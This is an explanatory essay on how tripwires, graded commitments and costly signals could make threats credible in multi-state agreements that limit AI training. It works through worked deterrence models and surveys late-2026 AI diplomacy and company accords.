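# Graded Commitments and Tripwires in Multi-Party AI Agreements

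## What tripwires and graded commitments are

In international agreements, a tripwire is a piece of evidence paired with a response that the parties have announced they will make if inspectors find it. A graded commitment is a set of responses that grow more severe as violations grow more serious. Both ideas come largely from the study of military deterrence. Writers on AI policy have borrowed them for agreements in which states or companies would limit how they build AI systems.

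In a hypothetical case, five states agree that none of them will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Developers train a model by running data through many specialised chips, often for months, to build up its abilities. Two years later, satellite photographs show new power lines running to a warehouse in one of the five, State X, and customs records show that State X bought more chips than it declared. The other four suspect it of carrying out a forbidden training run. State X replies that it uses the warehouse to forecast the weather.

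A *commitment* is a pledge to do, or not to do, something in the future. Each of the five has made one, to stay under the limit, and probably a second, to act in some way against a signatory that exceeds it. A commitment is *credible* when the party receiving it believes it, usually because the pledger would benefit from carrying it out when the time comes. If the four sell chips to State X, they can stop without losing much, so State X has reason to believe that they would. A threat to bomb the warehouse is harder to believe if the bombing might start a war that neither side wants.

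*Deterrence* means preventing an act by making others expect to lose more than they gain from it. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises the strategist Thomas Schelling's classic account, in which the deterring side must communicate its threat clearly, aim it at something the other side values, and make it credible. It must also provide *assurance* by convincing the other side that a party which complies will not be punished or exploited. State X, for example, needs to expect that the four will leave it alone if it stays under the limit and that they are not secretly training large models of their own.

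Lonergan also separates deterrence from compellence, which aims to change behaviour that has already begun. If State X is training a forbidden model, deterrence has failed for this run, and the four now want it to stop. The sanctions they threatened beforehand may still help, but State X would have to give up something it has started, publicly and under pressure.

The *red line* in this story is the act the four say they will not tolerate, a training run above the limit. The *trigger* is the observable evidence that counts as proof that State X crossed it. The agreement might specify, for instance, that an undeclared site drawing more than a set amount of electricity for thirty days counts as a violation unless inspectors can look inside. State X might cross the red line without setting off the trigger by spreading a forbidden run over many small sites, or it might set off the trigger when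 it really is just forecasting the weather. With AI, the trigger is likely to be a poor match for the red line. Lonergan points out that a state trying to deter the development of some future system may be unable to say concretely what the system would be like, or to define reliable signs that a rival is close to having it. She adds that such a policy assumes there is a clear moment when a state gains the capability. A limit on computation avoids part of this difficulty because inspectors can measure computation, but it regulates an input rather than the danger itself.

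### Three uses of the word

People who write about AI and security use "tripwire" for at least three things, and arguments that are sound for one can fail for another.

The military use is the oldest of the three. A *tripwire force* is a small group of troops that a government stations where an attack would hit them. The troops cannot stop the attack, but once some of them are dead, their country will find it very hard to stay out of the conflict. The force may work even if nobody has written down what the response will be, because the deaths create pressure to respond.

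AI companies use the word "tripwire", or the idea, for a threshold in their own safety policies. A developer states that if tests show a model has some dangerous ability, it will add particular safeguards or pause. This is an *if-then commitment*. The company sets the threshold, normally runs the tests, and applies the response to its own product. There is no opponent to deter, and the company can rewrite the policy.

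The remaining use, an alarm that sets off a response, matters most for an agreement among several parties. Here a *tripwire* is a trigger joined to a response announced in advance. Both parts are necessary. If State X's warehouse has electricity meters but nobody has said what follows from a high reading, the meters are only a monitoring system. A general warning that cheating will have "serious consequences" is only a threat, and it leaves State X to guess what would count as cheating and what the consequences would be.

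In the military case, soldiers under fire make a response feel close to automatic. A capability threshold or an electricity meter does not, though people may assume by analogy that it does. Any force it has must come from the rules and incentives around it.

### Graded, differentiated, automatic

Suppose the five states had agreed on a schedule of responses. If a state declares its chips late, the others protest. If it refuses an inspection, they stop selling it chips. If it starts a training run above the limit, they impose broad economic sanctions, and if it continues the run after they demand that it stop, they may launch a military strike on the data centre.

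That schedule is a *graded* commitment because the responses become harsher as the violations become more serious. It is also a *differentiated* commitment, which names different kinds of response (diplomatic, economic, military, automatic) for different violations or different parties. The two properties often go together, but a commitment can have either one alone. Tariffs of 10, 30 and 100 per cent for three levels of violation are graded, but they are all the same kind of response. An agreement that had one ally impose sanctions and another cut off cloud computing, whatever the violation, would be differentiated by party but not graded.

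Responses also differ in what sets them going. An *automatic response* follows from the trigger without a fresh decision, whether by law, procedure or machine, while leaders must still choose to carry out a *discretionary response*. In the schedule above, chip sales might stop automatically because every export licence lapses ten days after a refused inspection, while the strike would surely stay at the discretion of leaders. Severity doesn't determine which kind a response is, since a protest can be discretionary and a very harsh penalty can be automatic. Automatic responses also vary in how easily they can be stopped. A legislature can repeal a law, and an official can override a procedure, so it is often more useful to ask how hard a response would be to stop than whether it is automatic.

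### How much belief a threat needs

Whether a threat deters depends partly on how bad the response would be and partly on how likely the violator thinks it is. A simple model shows the tradeoff. Let B be what State X gains from the forbidden run, C what it loses if the others respond, and R the probability that State X assigns to a response.

Some responses undo the gain as well as imposing a loss. A strike that destroys the data centre, with the half-trained model inside it, would be one. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, uses this assumption for a coalition that must decide whether to retaliate against an attacker. Applied to State X, it means that with probability 1 − R the state keeps B, and with probability R it loses C and has gained nothing. Breaking the limit is then worth, on average,

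(1 − R)B − RC.

Staying within the limit is worth zero. State X does better to comply when the expression is negative, and rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

R > B/(B + C).

Many responses only punish. A tariff does not delete a trained model. In that case State X has B whatever happens and risks losing C on top of it, so that breaking the limit is worth B − RC, and the condition becomes

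R > B/C.

Invented numbers show how different the two conditions can be. Suppose the forbidden run is worth 10 to State X. A strike that would undo this gain and inflict a further loss of 40 deters State X if it believes the strike is more than 20% likely, since 10/(10 + 40) is one fifth. Sanctions that would inflict a loss of 5 but leave State X with the model cannot deter it, because the probability would have to exceed 10/5, or 200%. Even if State X were certain of the sanctions, it would come out 5 ahead.

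| Response (the run is worth 10) | Loss to State X | What happens to the gain | Belief needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike that destroys the model | 40 | undone | above 20% |
| Strike after State X has copied the model elsewhere | 40 | kept | above 25% |
| Sanctions | 5 | kept | none is enough |
| Sanctions that also make State X give up the model | 5 | undone | above 67% |

Whether the violator keeps its gain matters a great deal for the sanctions but little for the strike. A response that only punishes has to harm the violator more than the violation benefits it, even if the response is certain. A response that removes the gain can in principle deter with quite a small penalty, if the violator is sure enough that it will come. This matters for AI in particular because a finished model is a file that State X can copy. Cutting off chips or power during the training run might still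 deny State X what it wanted, but doing so a month after the run ended would only punish it.

R also combines several steps. State X has to think that the others will notice the run and then act on it. If it puts the chance of their noticing at one half, even the strike in the first row deters only if State X thinks that the four, after noticing, would go through with it more than 40% of the time.

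Assurance enters the sum once compliance stops being safe. Aambø gives the name F to the probability that a coalition retaliates by mistake when no attack has taken place, and treats it as a measure of escalation risk. One can put it into the violator's calculation too. If State X thinks that it will suffer the strike with probability F even though it complies, then compliance is worth −FC instead of zero, and the condition for a gain-undoing response rises to

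R > (B + FC)/(B + C).

When F is 10%, the threat of a strike deters a state only if the state believes there is at least a 28% chance it would be carried out, up from 20% before. The threshold rises because a state that expects to be struck whether or not it complies has less reason to comply.

These calculations do not predict what a real government would do. Aambø calls the original model deliberately simplified and not realistic. It measures gain and loss in the same units, gives only the attacker a strategic choice, and assumes the attacker maximises an average. The model is most useful for showing which quantities matter, and B is probably the one most likely to cause trouble with AI. Lonergan warns that if governments generally believe an advanced system would bring an enormous strategic advantage, there may be no effective way to dissuade them from building it. In the formula, if the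 run is worth 200 to State X instead of 10, the gain-undoing strike deters State X only if State X puts the strike's probability above 83%, and a strike that leaves State X with a copy cannot deter it at all.

### AI agreements at the end of 2026

No multi-party AI agreement known to be in force at the start of December 2026 contains a schedule like the one the five imaginary states adopted. So far there have been only dialogue, voluntary accords and proposals.

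In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. In the public statements that EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reviewed in mid-November, the two governments did not say what would count as an incident or what either should do after an alert.

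President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is recognisably a red line, but it has no known trigger or response. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two leaders also signed a "peace declaration" with President Putin in Shenzhen, which promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release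 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

A group of mostly smaller powers has asked for more. In September, leaders of some twenty countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". (The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* counts 20 countries, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21.) They want the United Nations to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Of the state-level texts covered here, this comes closest to a tripwire because it links a threshold to a response, although the response is only a meeting. The call is only a request, and The Tribune notes that neither the United States nor China signed it. Researchers have drafted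 treaties that go much further, but none is in force.

Six American firms have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). They met administration officials on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that January date to review compliance. These commitments have deadlines, unlike any the two governments have made to each other, but Tam's *United States*, a survey of American rules for AI developers, classes the accord among voluntary safeguards, and CNA mentions no penalty for a company that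 misses a date. Tam also describes bills, which Congress has not passed, that would create mandatory audits and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems.

The UN General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

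## What makes a threatened response believable

Announcing a response is easy, so State X learns very little from the announcement alone. Suppose the other four signatories declare that they will impose broad sanctions if State X begins a forbidden training run. They have good reason to declare this whether or not they are ready to bear the lost trade, because State X might believe them and drop the plan. State X therefore has to guess their *resolve*, meaning how much they would be willing to lose rather than give way, which only they know.

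A signal helps others judge a party's resolve if a party with little resolve would lose too much by sending it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to send such a signal. They can *sink costs* by spending resources now that they can't recover, such as by mobilising troops. Or they can *tie their hands* by creating *audience costs*, which are penalties they will suffer later, at home or abroad, if they make a threat and back down. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a work on American security commitments, traces the second idea to Schelling's game theory of the 1950s.

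In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. They bear a sunk cost even when the threat works, but they bear an audience cost only if they are challenged and then retreat. Tying their hands also raises the risk of war, since a leader who has made retreat harder may end up fighting when it would have been better to give way. Fearon left it as a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to work in every real crisis.

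### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the signaller bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what it does afterwards. The signaller bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later, while an audience cost comes later and depends on whether the signaller keeps its word. Combining the two properties gives four types of cost, and Quek named the two that Fearon left out. *Instalment costs* come later, whatever the signaller does. *Reducible costs* come immediately, but the signaller recovers some of the money or effort if it does what it said it would do.

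CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, applied the four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The last column of the table gives examples from that work.

| Kind of cost | When the signaller pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Building facilities to test and evaluate AI systems |
| Instalment | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Continued verification of AI systems, and accounting for the chips in data centres |
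| Audience (tied hands) | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers part of the cost by keeping its word | Investing in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

Some of these examples fit their categories better than others. A public commitment to test models ties a government's hands only if somebody would punish the government for dropping it. CSET also lists licensing requirements for algorithms among the sunk costs, but companies would presumably bear much of that expense, and a government can repeal a licensing rule.

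Quek illustrates instalment costs with an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost. Running it, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year for a NATO base with twenty warheads, is an instalment cost, and so is the continuing risk of an accident. A state can announce years of instalments and then stop paying them, which it cannot do with a sunk cost. Quek suggests that when the temptation to stop is strong, the signaller needs some form of tied hands to make the instalments believable. Inspections and chip accounting under an AI agreement would have the same problem, since each year's budget would be a new chance to cut them, though the other parties would be able to see the cut.

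*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how a country could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, illustrates reducible costs with Quek's example of bomb shelters. A state pays for shelters when it builds them, but it loses fewer people if it carries out its threat to go to war. A stockpile could support a threat of sanctions in a similar way. If the four import a mineral from State X, they can stockpile it now. The stockpile costs money, but it makes up for some of that cost if they cut off trade, because it eases the shortage. State X can see that sanctions would now hurt the four less.

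Quek then ran controlled experiments on how credible people found each kind of signal. Sunk, instalment and audience costs raised credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs raised it even when they were low. Officials reading intelligence about a rival may reason differently from the participants in these experiments. Still, the results count against small gestures, which are the kind governments can most easily agree to make.

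### A model with two kinds of defender

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) returns to Fearon's pair of signals and examines what happens when a state cannot create audience costs as large as it would like. In the model, a defender holds a prize that a challenger wants. A *resolved* defender values the prize enough to fight for it, and an *unresolved* one would rather let it go. Only the defender knows which type it is, and only the challenger knows how badly it wants the prize. The defender sends a signal, the challenger decides whether to attack, and the defender then decides whether to fight.

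The model is about military crises and uses "war" literally. One can still treat the limit on computation as the prize, State X as the challenger and the four governments as a single defender, although four governments rarely act as one.

The numbers come from one of the paper's illustrations, with one spending level added to make the sunk-cost case work out exactly. The prize is worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one. The defender would win a war 60% of the time, and war lowers its payoff by 1.5. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 to the resolved defender, so it fights. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02 to the unresolved defender, so it gives up the prize and gets zero. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the defender is resolved, and the challenger knows these odds.

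War costs the challenger 0.4, and the prize is worth some amount v to it, anywhere from 0 to 1.5 with equal likelihood. Let μ be the probability that it assigns to the defender fighting, and p the defender's chance of winning. Attacking is then worth

μ[(1 − p)v − 0.4] + (1 − μ)v

on average, which is positive when v exceeds 0.4μ/(1 − pμ). A challenger certain of a fight attacks only if v is above 1. One challenger in three is that eager, and no signal will stop it. The other two in three would stay away from a defender that they knew to be resolved. If the defender can send no signal at all, challengers go by the odds of three in four, and only 36% of them stay away.

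#### Sinking a cost

An unresolved defender that passed for a resolved one would keep a prize worth 0.8 two times in three, for an average gain of 0.53. A resolved defender therefore has to spend 0.53 on its signal to make imitation pointless. It is willing to do so because it gains more from being left alone. In equilibrium the unresolved defender spends nothing, so challengers can tell the two apart. War happens only when a resolved defender meets a challenger that nothing could deter, which has a probability of 0.75 × 1/3, or 25%.

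#### Large audience costs

Suppose instead that the defender can stake something on its threat, which it loses only if it backs down. If it can stake 1.02 or more, even an unresolved defender would rather fight than retreat. It chooses to make the stake because keeping the prize two times in three and fighting the rest of the time is worth 2/3 × 0.8 − 1/3 × 1.02, or about 0.19, while giving up is worth zero. The stake makes the unresolved defender willing to fight, but it doesn't reveal whether a defender was resolved to begin with. The defender never loses the stake, because it never backs down. However, every challenger that attacks now meets resistance, so the chance of war rises from 25% to 33%.

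Large audience costs do not always have this side effect. If the challenger's valuation could go as high as 2.5, so that 60% of challengers could not be deterred, an unresolved defender would lose on average by committing itself to fight. Only a resolved defender would then make the threat, provided the stake was also large enough (0.54 is sufficient) to make bluffing unprofitable. War would be no more likely than with sunk costs, and the defender would give up nothing to send the signal. In both situations, large audience costs serve the defender better than sunk costs, in line with Fearon's result.

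#### Small audience costs

With the original numbers, a maximum stake of 0.6 is too small to make an unresolved defender fight. It is also too small to stop that defender from bluffing, since a bluff that every challenger believed would be worth 2/3 × 0.8 − 1/3 × 0.6, or 0.33. Challengers know this and discount the threat. In the resulting equilibrium, the resolved defender always makes the threat, and the unresolved one makes it two times in three. A challenger that hears the threat puts the chance of a fight at 82%.

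This doubt causes wars because some challengers suspect a bluff and attack a resolved defender they would have left alone had they known it was resolved. The chance of war is 43%, compared with 25% with sunk costs. Leaders will bluff if being caught does them little harm, which may be part of the answer to Fearon's puzzle about bluffing.

Being able to stake a little more can even leave the defender worse off. With a maximum stake of 0.4, the unresolved defender always bluffs, so the threat carries no information, and the defender loses the 0.4 whenever it is caught. Its average payoff is 0.97, less than the 1.03 it would get if it could not signal at all. Similarly, in an AI agreement, a pledge that would only somewhat embarrass a government for breaking it might be worse than making no pledge.

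### Fixing the signalling rule in advance

Sawada and colleagues propose a different way to use sunk costs. Before the defender knows whether it will be resolved, it commits to a rule for which visible action it will take if it is resolved and which if it is not. The rule does not commit it to fight, so it can still back down if attacked.

Without a binding rule, the signal is informative because it requires a sacrifice that keeps the unresolved defender from copying it. A binding rule makes copying impossible, so the two actions only have to look different, and the sacrifice can be as small as possible, say 0.1 instead of 0.53.

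The average loss then depends on which type of defender has to give up the 0.1, and it is smaller when the less likely type does. If the defender is resolved less than half the time, the rule should make the resolved type give it up, as in an ordinary costly signal. If the defender is resolved more than half the time, the unresolved type should give it up instead. In the example, the average loss would be 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 with the resolved type and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 with the unresolved type. So the resolved defender does nothing, the unresolved defender makes the small gesture, and a challenger that sees the gesture knows it can safely attack. The paper calls this a reversal of meaning, because inaction becomes the sign of strength.

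| What the defender can do | What happens | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send no signal | Challengers go by the known odds | 1.03 | 48% |
| Stake at most 0.6 | The unresolved defender bluffs two times in three | 1.09 | 43% |
| Sink a cost | The resolved defender spends 0.53 | 1.18 | 25% |
| Sink a cost under a binding rule | The unresolved defender spends 0.1 | 1.55 | 25% |
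| Stake 1.02 or more | Both defenders make the threat, and both would fight | 1.62 | 33% |

The ranking of the middle rows depends partly on the odds that the defender is resolved. If those odds were above about 85%, a stake of 0.6 would serve the defender better than sinking a cost without a rule. Sawada and colleagues prove that, given some technical assumptions and a low enough signaling cost, the binding rule's advantage over small audience costs holds whatever the odds, and that the rule also makes war less likely. Large audience costs still give the defender a higher payoff than the rule, but a government that also cares about avoiding war might prefer the rule.

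It is much less certain whether any government could bind itself in this way. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws and automated systems, and they point to existing arrangements that resemble such laws. The American DEFCON system matches each level of threat to expensive military preparations that an opponent can observe. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised against lowering the alert that day because the Russians would notice at once, but he wanted the bombers to stand down soon because the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts.

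However, the DEFCON level depends on how dangerous the situation looks, while the rule in the model has to depend on how willing the government is to fight. A law can only refer to things that officials or machines can observe, and willingness is at least partly in leaders' heads. An AI agreement might approximate this willingness by having each parliament vote every year on whether to fund sanctions against a violator. Outsiders can see a vote, though it would only roughly indicate what the government would do in a crisis.

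The rule must also hold when the government most wants to escape it. In the example, an unresolved defender that obeys the rule spends 0.1, reveals its weakness and loses the prize. If it secretly ignored the rule and did nothing, challengers would take it for a resolved defender, and it would gain 0.53 on average. The model assumes that it can't do this. Sawada and colleagues leave for later work the case in which a government can change the plan or override the machine. A legislature also seems unlikely to pass a law that obliges the government to announce when it would give in, although a law that asked for a small gesture from a resolved government might be easier to defend in public. But a very small gesture may go unnoticed, and an outsider who has never heard of the rule would learn nothing from a government's inaction.

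### How large audience costs are

A lot depends, then, on how much backing down hurts leaders. The evidence that it hurts them to some degree is fairly good. Sawada and colleagues cite eight studies consistent with audience costs, starting with Michael Tomz's 2007 experiments. Some deal with authoritarian governments, which matters because an AI agreement without China would leave out one of the main developers.

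They see weaker evidence that audience costs are usually high enough to change what leaders do. They cite five works on this point, including Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard's 2011 article "The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound" and Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 historical analysis. They also refer to Shiping Tang's quasi-meta-analysis of the case evidence, published in July 2026, but don't report its conclusion. They think the ability to create large audience costs is rare.

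Experiments and histories may be measuring different things. Experimenters can tell participants exactly what a leader threatened and exactly how the leader backed down. Real leaders can word a threat vaguely, then later deny making it or argue that circumstances changed. If audience costs depend on how clearly everyone can recognise a broken promise, a written schedule of triggers and responses should increase them by removing some of those excuses. By the same reasoning, the unwritten American and Chinese understanding on military AI gives an audience very little to hold either leader to.

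Quek's experiments fit the sceptical reading. If a threat that carries a low audience cost is no more believable than one that carries none, and if most audience costs are low, a public announcement alone will seldom persuade a rival. None of this work is about AI agreements. Voters who fear AI might punish a retreat more severely than they punish one in a distant territorial dispute, but no case has yet arisen that would test this.

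### When the gain outgrows the penalty

Patell and Guest study the problem of assurance, in which the signaller wants to prove that it would hold back, rather than that it would act, as in the cases so far. They imagine that the United States is about to develop AI that would give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but a rival that feared it might start a war to prevent it. The United States would then want to convince its rivals that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival.

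Patell and Guest find that the prospect of so much power makes two familiar difficulties worse. One, which they call the *power shift* problem, is that a penalty must still matter after the balance of power has changed. Suppose an aggressive government would value dominating its rivals at 100. Its promise not to do so is credible only if the penalty for breaking it would be worth at least 100 by the standards of the new situation. A forfeit of several hundred billion dollars might look enormous today but trivial to a country whose economy had grown many times over with the help of AI.

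Audience costs are unlikely to provide a penalty that large. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments would disapprove, but they usually hold one another to account through future dealings, which a dominant state would need less. A government might still prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a frightened one, so breaking the promise would carry some penalty, but Patell and Guest think it would probably be too small to make a promise credible by itself.

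Sunk costs do even worse at making an assurance believable. In the model by Sawada and colleagues, which deals with threats, a resolved defender gains more from deterring an attack than an unresolved one does, so there is an amount that only the resolved defender will pay. With assurance, the party that ought to be unwilling to pay has the most to gain. Suppose that the United States would lose 20 in a preventive war. A restrained government will pay up to 20 for a signal that prevents the war, but an aggressive one will pay up to 120, because the signal also leaves it free to gain 100 later. Any signal too expensive for the aggressive government is therefore too expensive for the restrained one as well. Instalment costs fail in the same way, since the signaller pays them whether or not it keeps its promise.

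Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising because such costs do not depend on an indignant audience. For instance, a state could put valuable assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its promise. The assets would have to be worth more to the state than what it could gain by breaking the promise.

An ordinary limit on computation has the same difficulty if the forbidden run grows more valuable every year. The signatories would have to keep raising their penalties just to deter State X as well as they did at the start.

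Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could try to increase its audience costs. Congress could insist on being consulted before the government used force against a foreign state, so that a president who wanted to break the promise would face objections in advance. They warn that the wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might fall outside that definition because it might involve no soldiers in combat and end within an afternoon. An agreement among several states could leave the same gap if it defined its red lines by what past violations looked like.

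### When intentions change

The other difficulty is the *type shift* problem. In most signalling models, a government is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way. In practice, elections and appointments bring in new people, and the same people may want different things once they have more power. Even if a government signals honestly, a rival may learn little about the government that will be in office when the advantage arrives. Threats have this weakness too, since State X may believe that the present leaders of the four would impose sanctions but expect their successors not to.

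Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival could tolerate. Let c be what a preventive war would cost the rival, V what it would lose if the other side used its advantage against it, and p the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive in time. If the rival does nothing, it expects to lose pV. It therefore refrains from attacking only if

p ≤ c/V.

If the rival would lose 20 by going to war and 100 by being dominated, it can accept up to a 20% chance that the other side changes for the worse. Above that, it attacks even though it fully believes the present government's assurances. Continued diplomacy can help a little, because each meeting gives the rival new evidence about who is in charge and what they want. But private assurances are easy to make, so the rival will discount them.

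The argument so far assumes the rival is certain the advantage is coming, but Patell and Guest reply that real governments would be much less sure. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would want to use it. Each doubt reduces the reassurance the rival needs. In the example above, suppose the rival sees a 30% chance that an American government with the advantage would use it. If the rival were certain the advantage was coming, it would attack, because 30% is above the limit of 20%. If it thought the advantage had only a 50% chance of arriving, the overall danger would be 15%, and it would hold back without any new assurance. A rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American promises need to last only until then.

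The reply seems right about the present, and it means modest measures are worth more than the starkest version of the argument implies. But it depends on a doubt that better AI systems would tend to remove. As evidence accumulated that an advantage was possible and that one country was about to have it, rivals would want firmer assurance just as the gain from breaking a promise was growing. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not be enough against a rival already convinced of both the advantage and the intention to use it. They add that the United States might not learn whether its assurances had been convincing until it was too late to offer better ones.

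## Naming some responses military and others diplomatic

The four also have to decide which response goes with which violation. The schedule they adopted runs from a protest over a late declaration to a strike on the data centre. The argument for this schedule over a simpler threat to strike for any breach is that State X will believe the whole schedule, but would believe the single threat only for the worst breaches.

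### The argument for differentiation

Step by step, the argument is:

1. State X believes a threat if carrying it out would be worth the cost to the four when the time came.
2. Over a minor breach, a strike would not be worth its cost to the four, but sanctions might be.
3. So State X will doubt the threat of a strike over a minor breach and believe the threat of sanctions.

The schedule deters better than the single threat only if the milder response also hurts enough. State X may be certain that a late declaration will bring a protest but not mind the protest.

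The premise about cost is sound but can be applied too narrowly. A government that lets a minor breach pass may suffer more harm than the breach itself causes, because other states are watching. If the four think that a small retreat now will invite larger violations later, they might strike over something that isn't worth a strike on its own, and State X might expect them to. But bombing a country over late paperwork would alarm governments that might otherwise support the agreement. Reputation can therefore make the single threat more or less believable, depending on whose opinion the four care about.

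The label "military" or "economic" is only a rough guide to what a response would cost the four, so State X should look at the cost itself. The premise about strikes and sanctions assumes that military responses are expensive and diplomatic or economic ones are cheap, but there are plenty of exceptions. A naval patrol is military and costs fairly little. If one of the four earns a large part of its income by selling chips to State X, a lasting embargo may cost it more than a brief cyberattack on the warehouse's cooling system. The labels are still useful because everybody can tell a sanction from an air strike. A government that meant to stop at a 30 per cent tariff might drift to 35 per cent, but it is very unlikely to drift into bombing.

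### An example with two breaches

In the earlier example, State X gained 10 from the forbidden training run. It lost that gain and another 40 if there was a strike, and lost 5 but kept the gain if there were sanctions. In this extended example, that run is the grave breach, and State X can also commit a minor one worth 2, such as running an undeclared cluster of chips for a month. State X thinks that a strike is 3% likely after the minor breach and 40% likely after the grave one, and that sanctions are 80% likely after either. As before, the probability that State X must assign to a response for it to deter a breach is B/(B + C) for a strike and B/C for sanctions.

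| | Minor breach (gain 2) | Grave breach (gain 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief needed for a strike to deter | 4.8% | 20% |
| State X's belief in a strike | 3% | 40% |
| Belief needed for sanctions to deter | 40% | none is enough |
| State X's belief in sanctions | 80% | 80% |
| Average value of the breach if the four threaten only strikes | 0.74 | −10 |
| Average value of the breach if the four threaten only sanctions | −2 | 6 |

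If the four name sanctions for the minor breach and a strike for the grave one, State X does better to commit neither. Neither response is enough alone, since strikes fail to deter the minor breach and sanctions fail to deter the grave one.

The threat of a strike almost deters the minor breach by itself, even though State X thinks a strike very unlikely. If the minor breach were worth 1 instead of 2, State X would need to think a strike only 2.4% likely to be deterred, and the single military threat would deter both breaches. A severe enough threat can therefore work even when it is implausible, so the case for differentiation depends on how implausible the threat is.

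The comparison also slightly understates how well the single threat deters. Four governments that have threatened only strikes could still impose sanctions, and State X would probably expect them to. Naming the sanctions improves deterrence only if it makes State X more confident that the four will impose them, for example because they have passed the necessary laws. It may also help if deterrence fails, since governments that have already agreed on a milder response don't have to choose in a hurry between bombing and doing nothing.

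### Reaching a grave breach in small steps

Suppose State X's estimate of the chance of sanctions falls from 80% to 30%, perhaps because one of the four has come to depend on State X's minerals. A minor breach is now worth 2 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.5 on average, so State X commits one, and can then commit more. After five, it has gained 10, as much as the grave breach would have brought, and lost an average of 7.5 to sanctions. On average it is 2.5 ahead, and it has not faced the 40% chance of a strike.

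Strategists call this salami slicing. Schelling compared it to a child who has been told not to go into the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades out a little, and no step is much worse than the one before. State X might do the same by training a model up to the limit, stopping, and continuing under a new project name.

A single military threat can be even more vulnerable to slicing than graded responses are. With strikes alone, each minor breach is worth 0.74, and five are worth 3.7 if a strike would undo only the latest step. The problem is that the response to each small step is too weak or too doubtful, not that responses are graded.

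The four could count the steps together. Suppose they announce that a fifth minor breach within two years counts as a grave one, and State X puts the chance of a strike at 40%, as it does for any grave breach. After four steps State X has gained 8. If a strike would undo everything gained so far, taking the fifth step would leave it with 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10 on average, so it does better to stop. Even an estimate of just over 4% would be enough to deter it, because it would be risking all its earlier gains for one more small step.

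This still leaves State X with 8. To stop it sooner, the four would have to count a second or third breach as grave and persuade State X that they might bomb it over a smaller total. At each of these steps, State X would have to see a 4% to 5% chance of being bombed, which is only a little above the 3% it started with. A cumulative rule looks promising for that reason, but it requires a shared record of past breaches, including those the four chose to overlook at the time.

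### What a diplomatic label gives away

The main objection to differentiation is that it tells a state in advance what response each violation would bring. If the four name sanctions as the response to an undeclared cluster, they tell State X that they won't bomb the cluster, and State X can work out whether having it is worth the sanctions.

In the example, a 3% chance of a strike lowers the value of the minor breach by 0.03 × (2 + 40) = 1.26. If State X thinks sanctions are only 30% likely, the breach is worth 0.5 when it has ruled out a strike, but 0.5 − 1.26 = −0.76 when it still thinks a strike is 3% likely. By naming sanctions, the four could therefore cause a breach that State X would otherwise have avoided, unless the announcement also convinced it that sanctions were more than 40% likely.

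Governments sometimes reveal in advance that they don't plan to respond with military force. In December 2021 President Biden threatened Russia with severe economic sanctions if it invaded Ukraine, but said he was not considering sending American troops there. Russia invaded in February 2022. Russia may never have expected American troops, so a vaguer statement might have made no difference, but Biden's statement removed whatever doubt it had.

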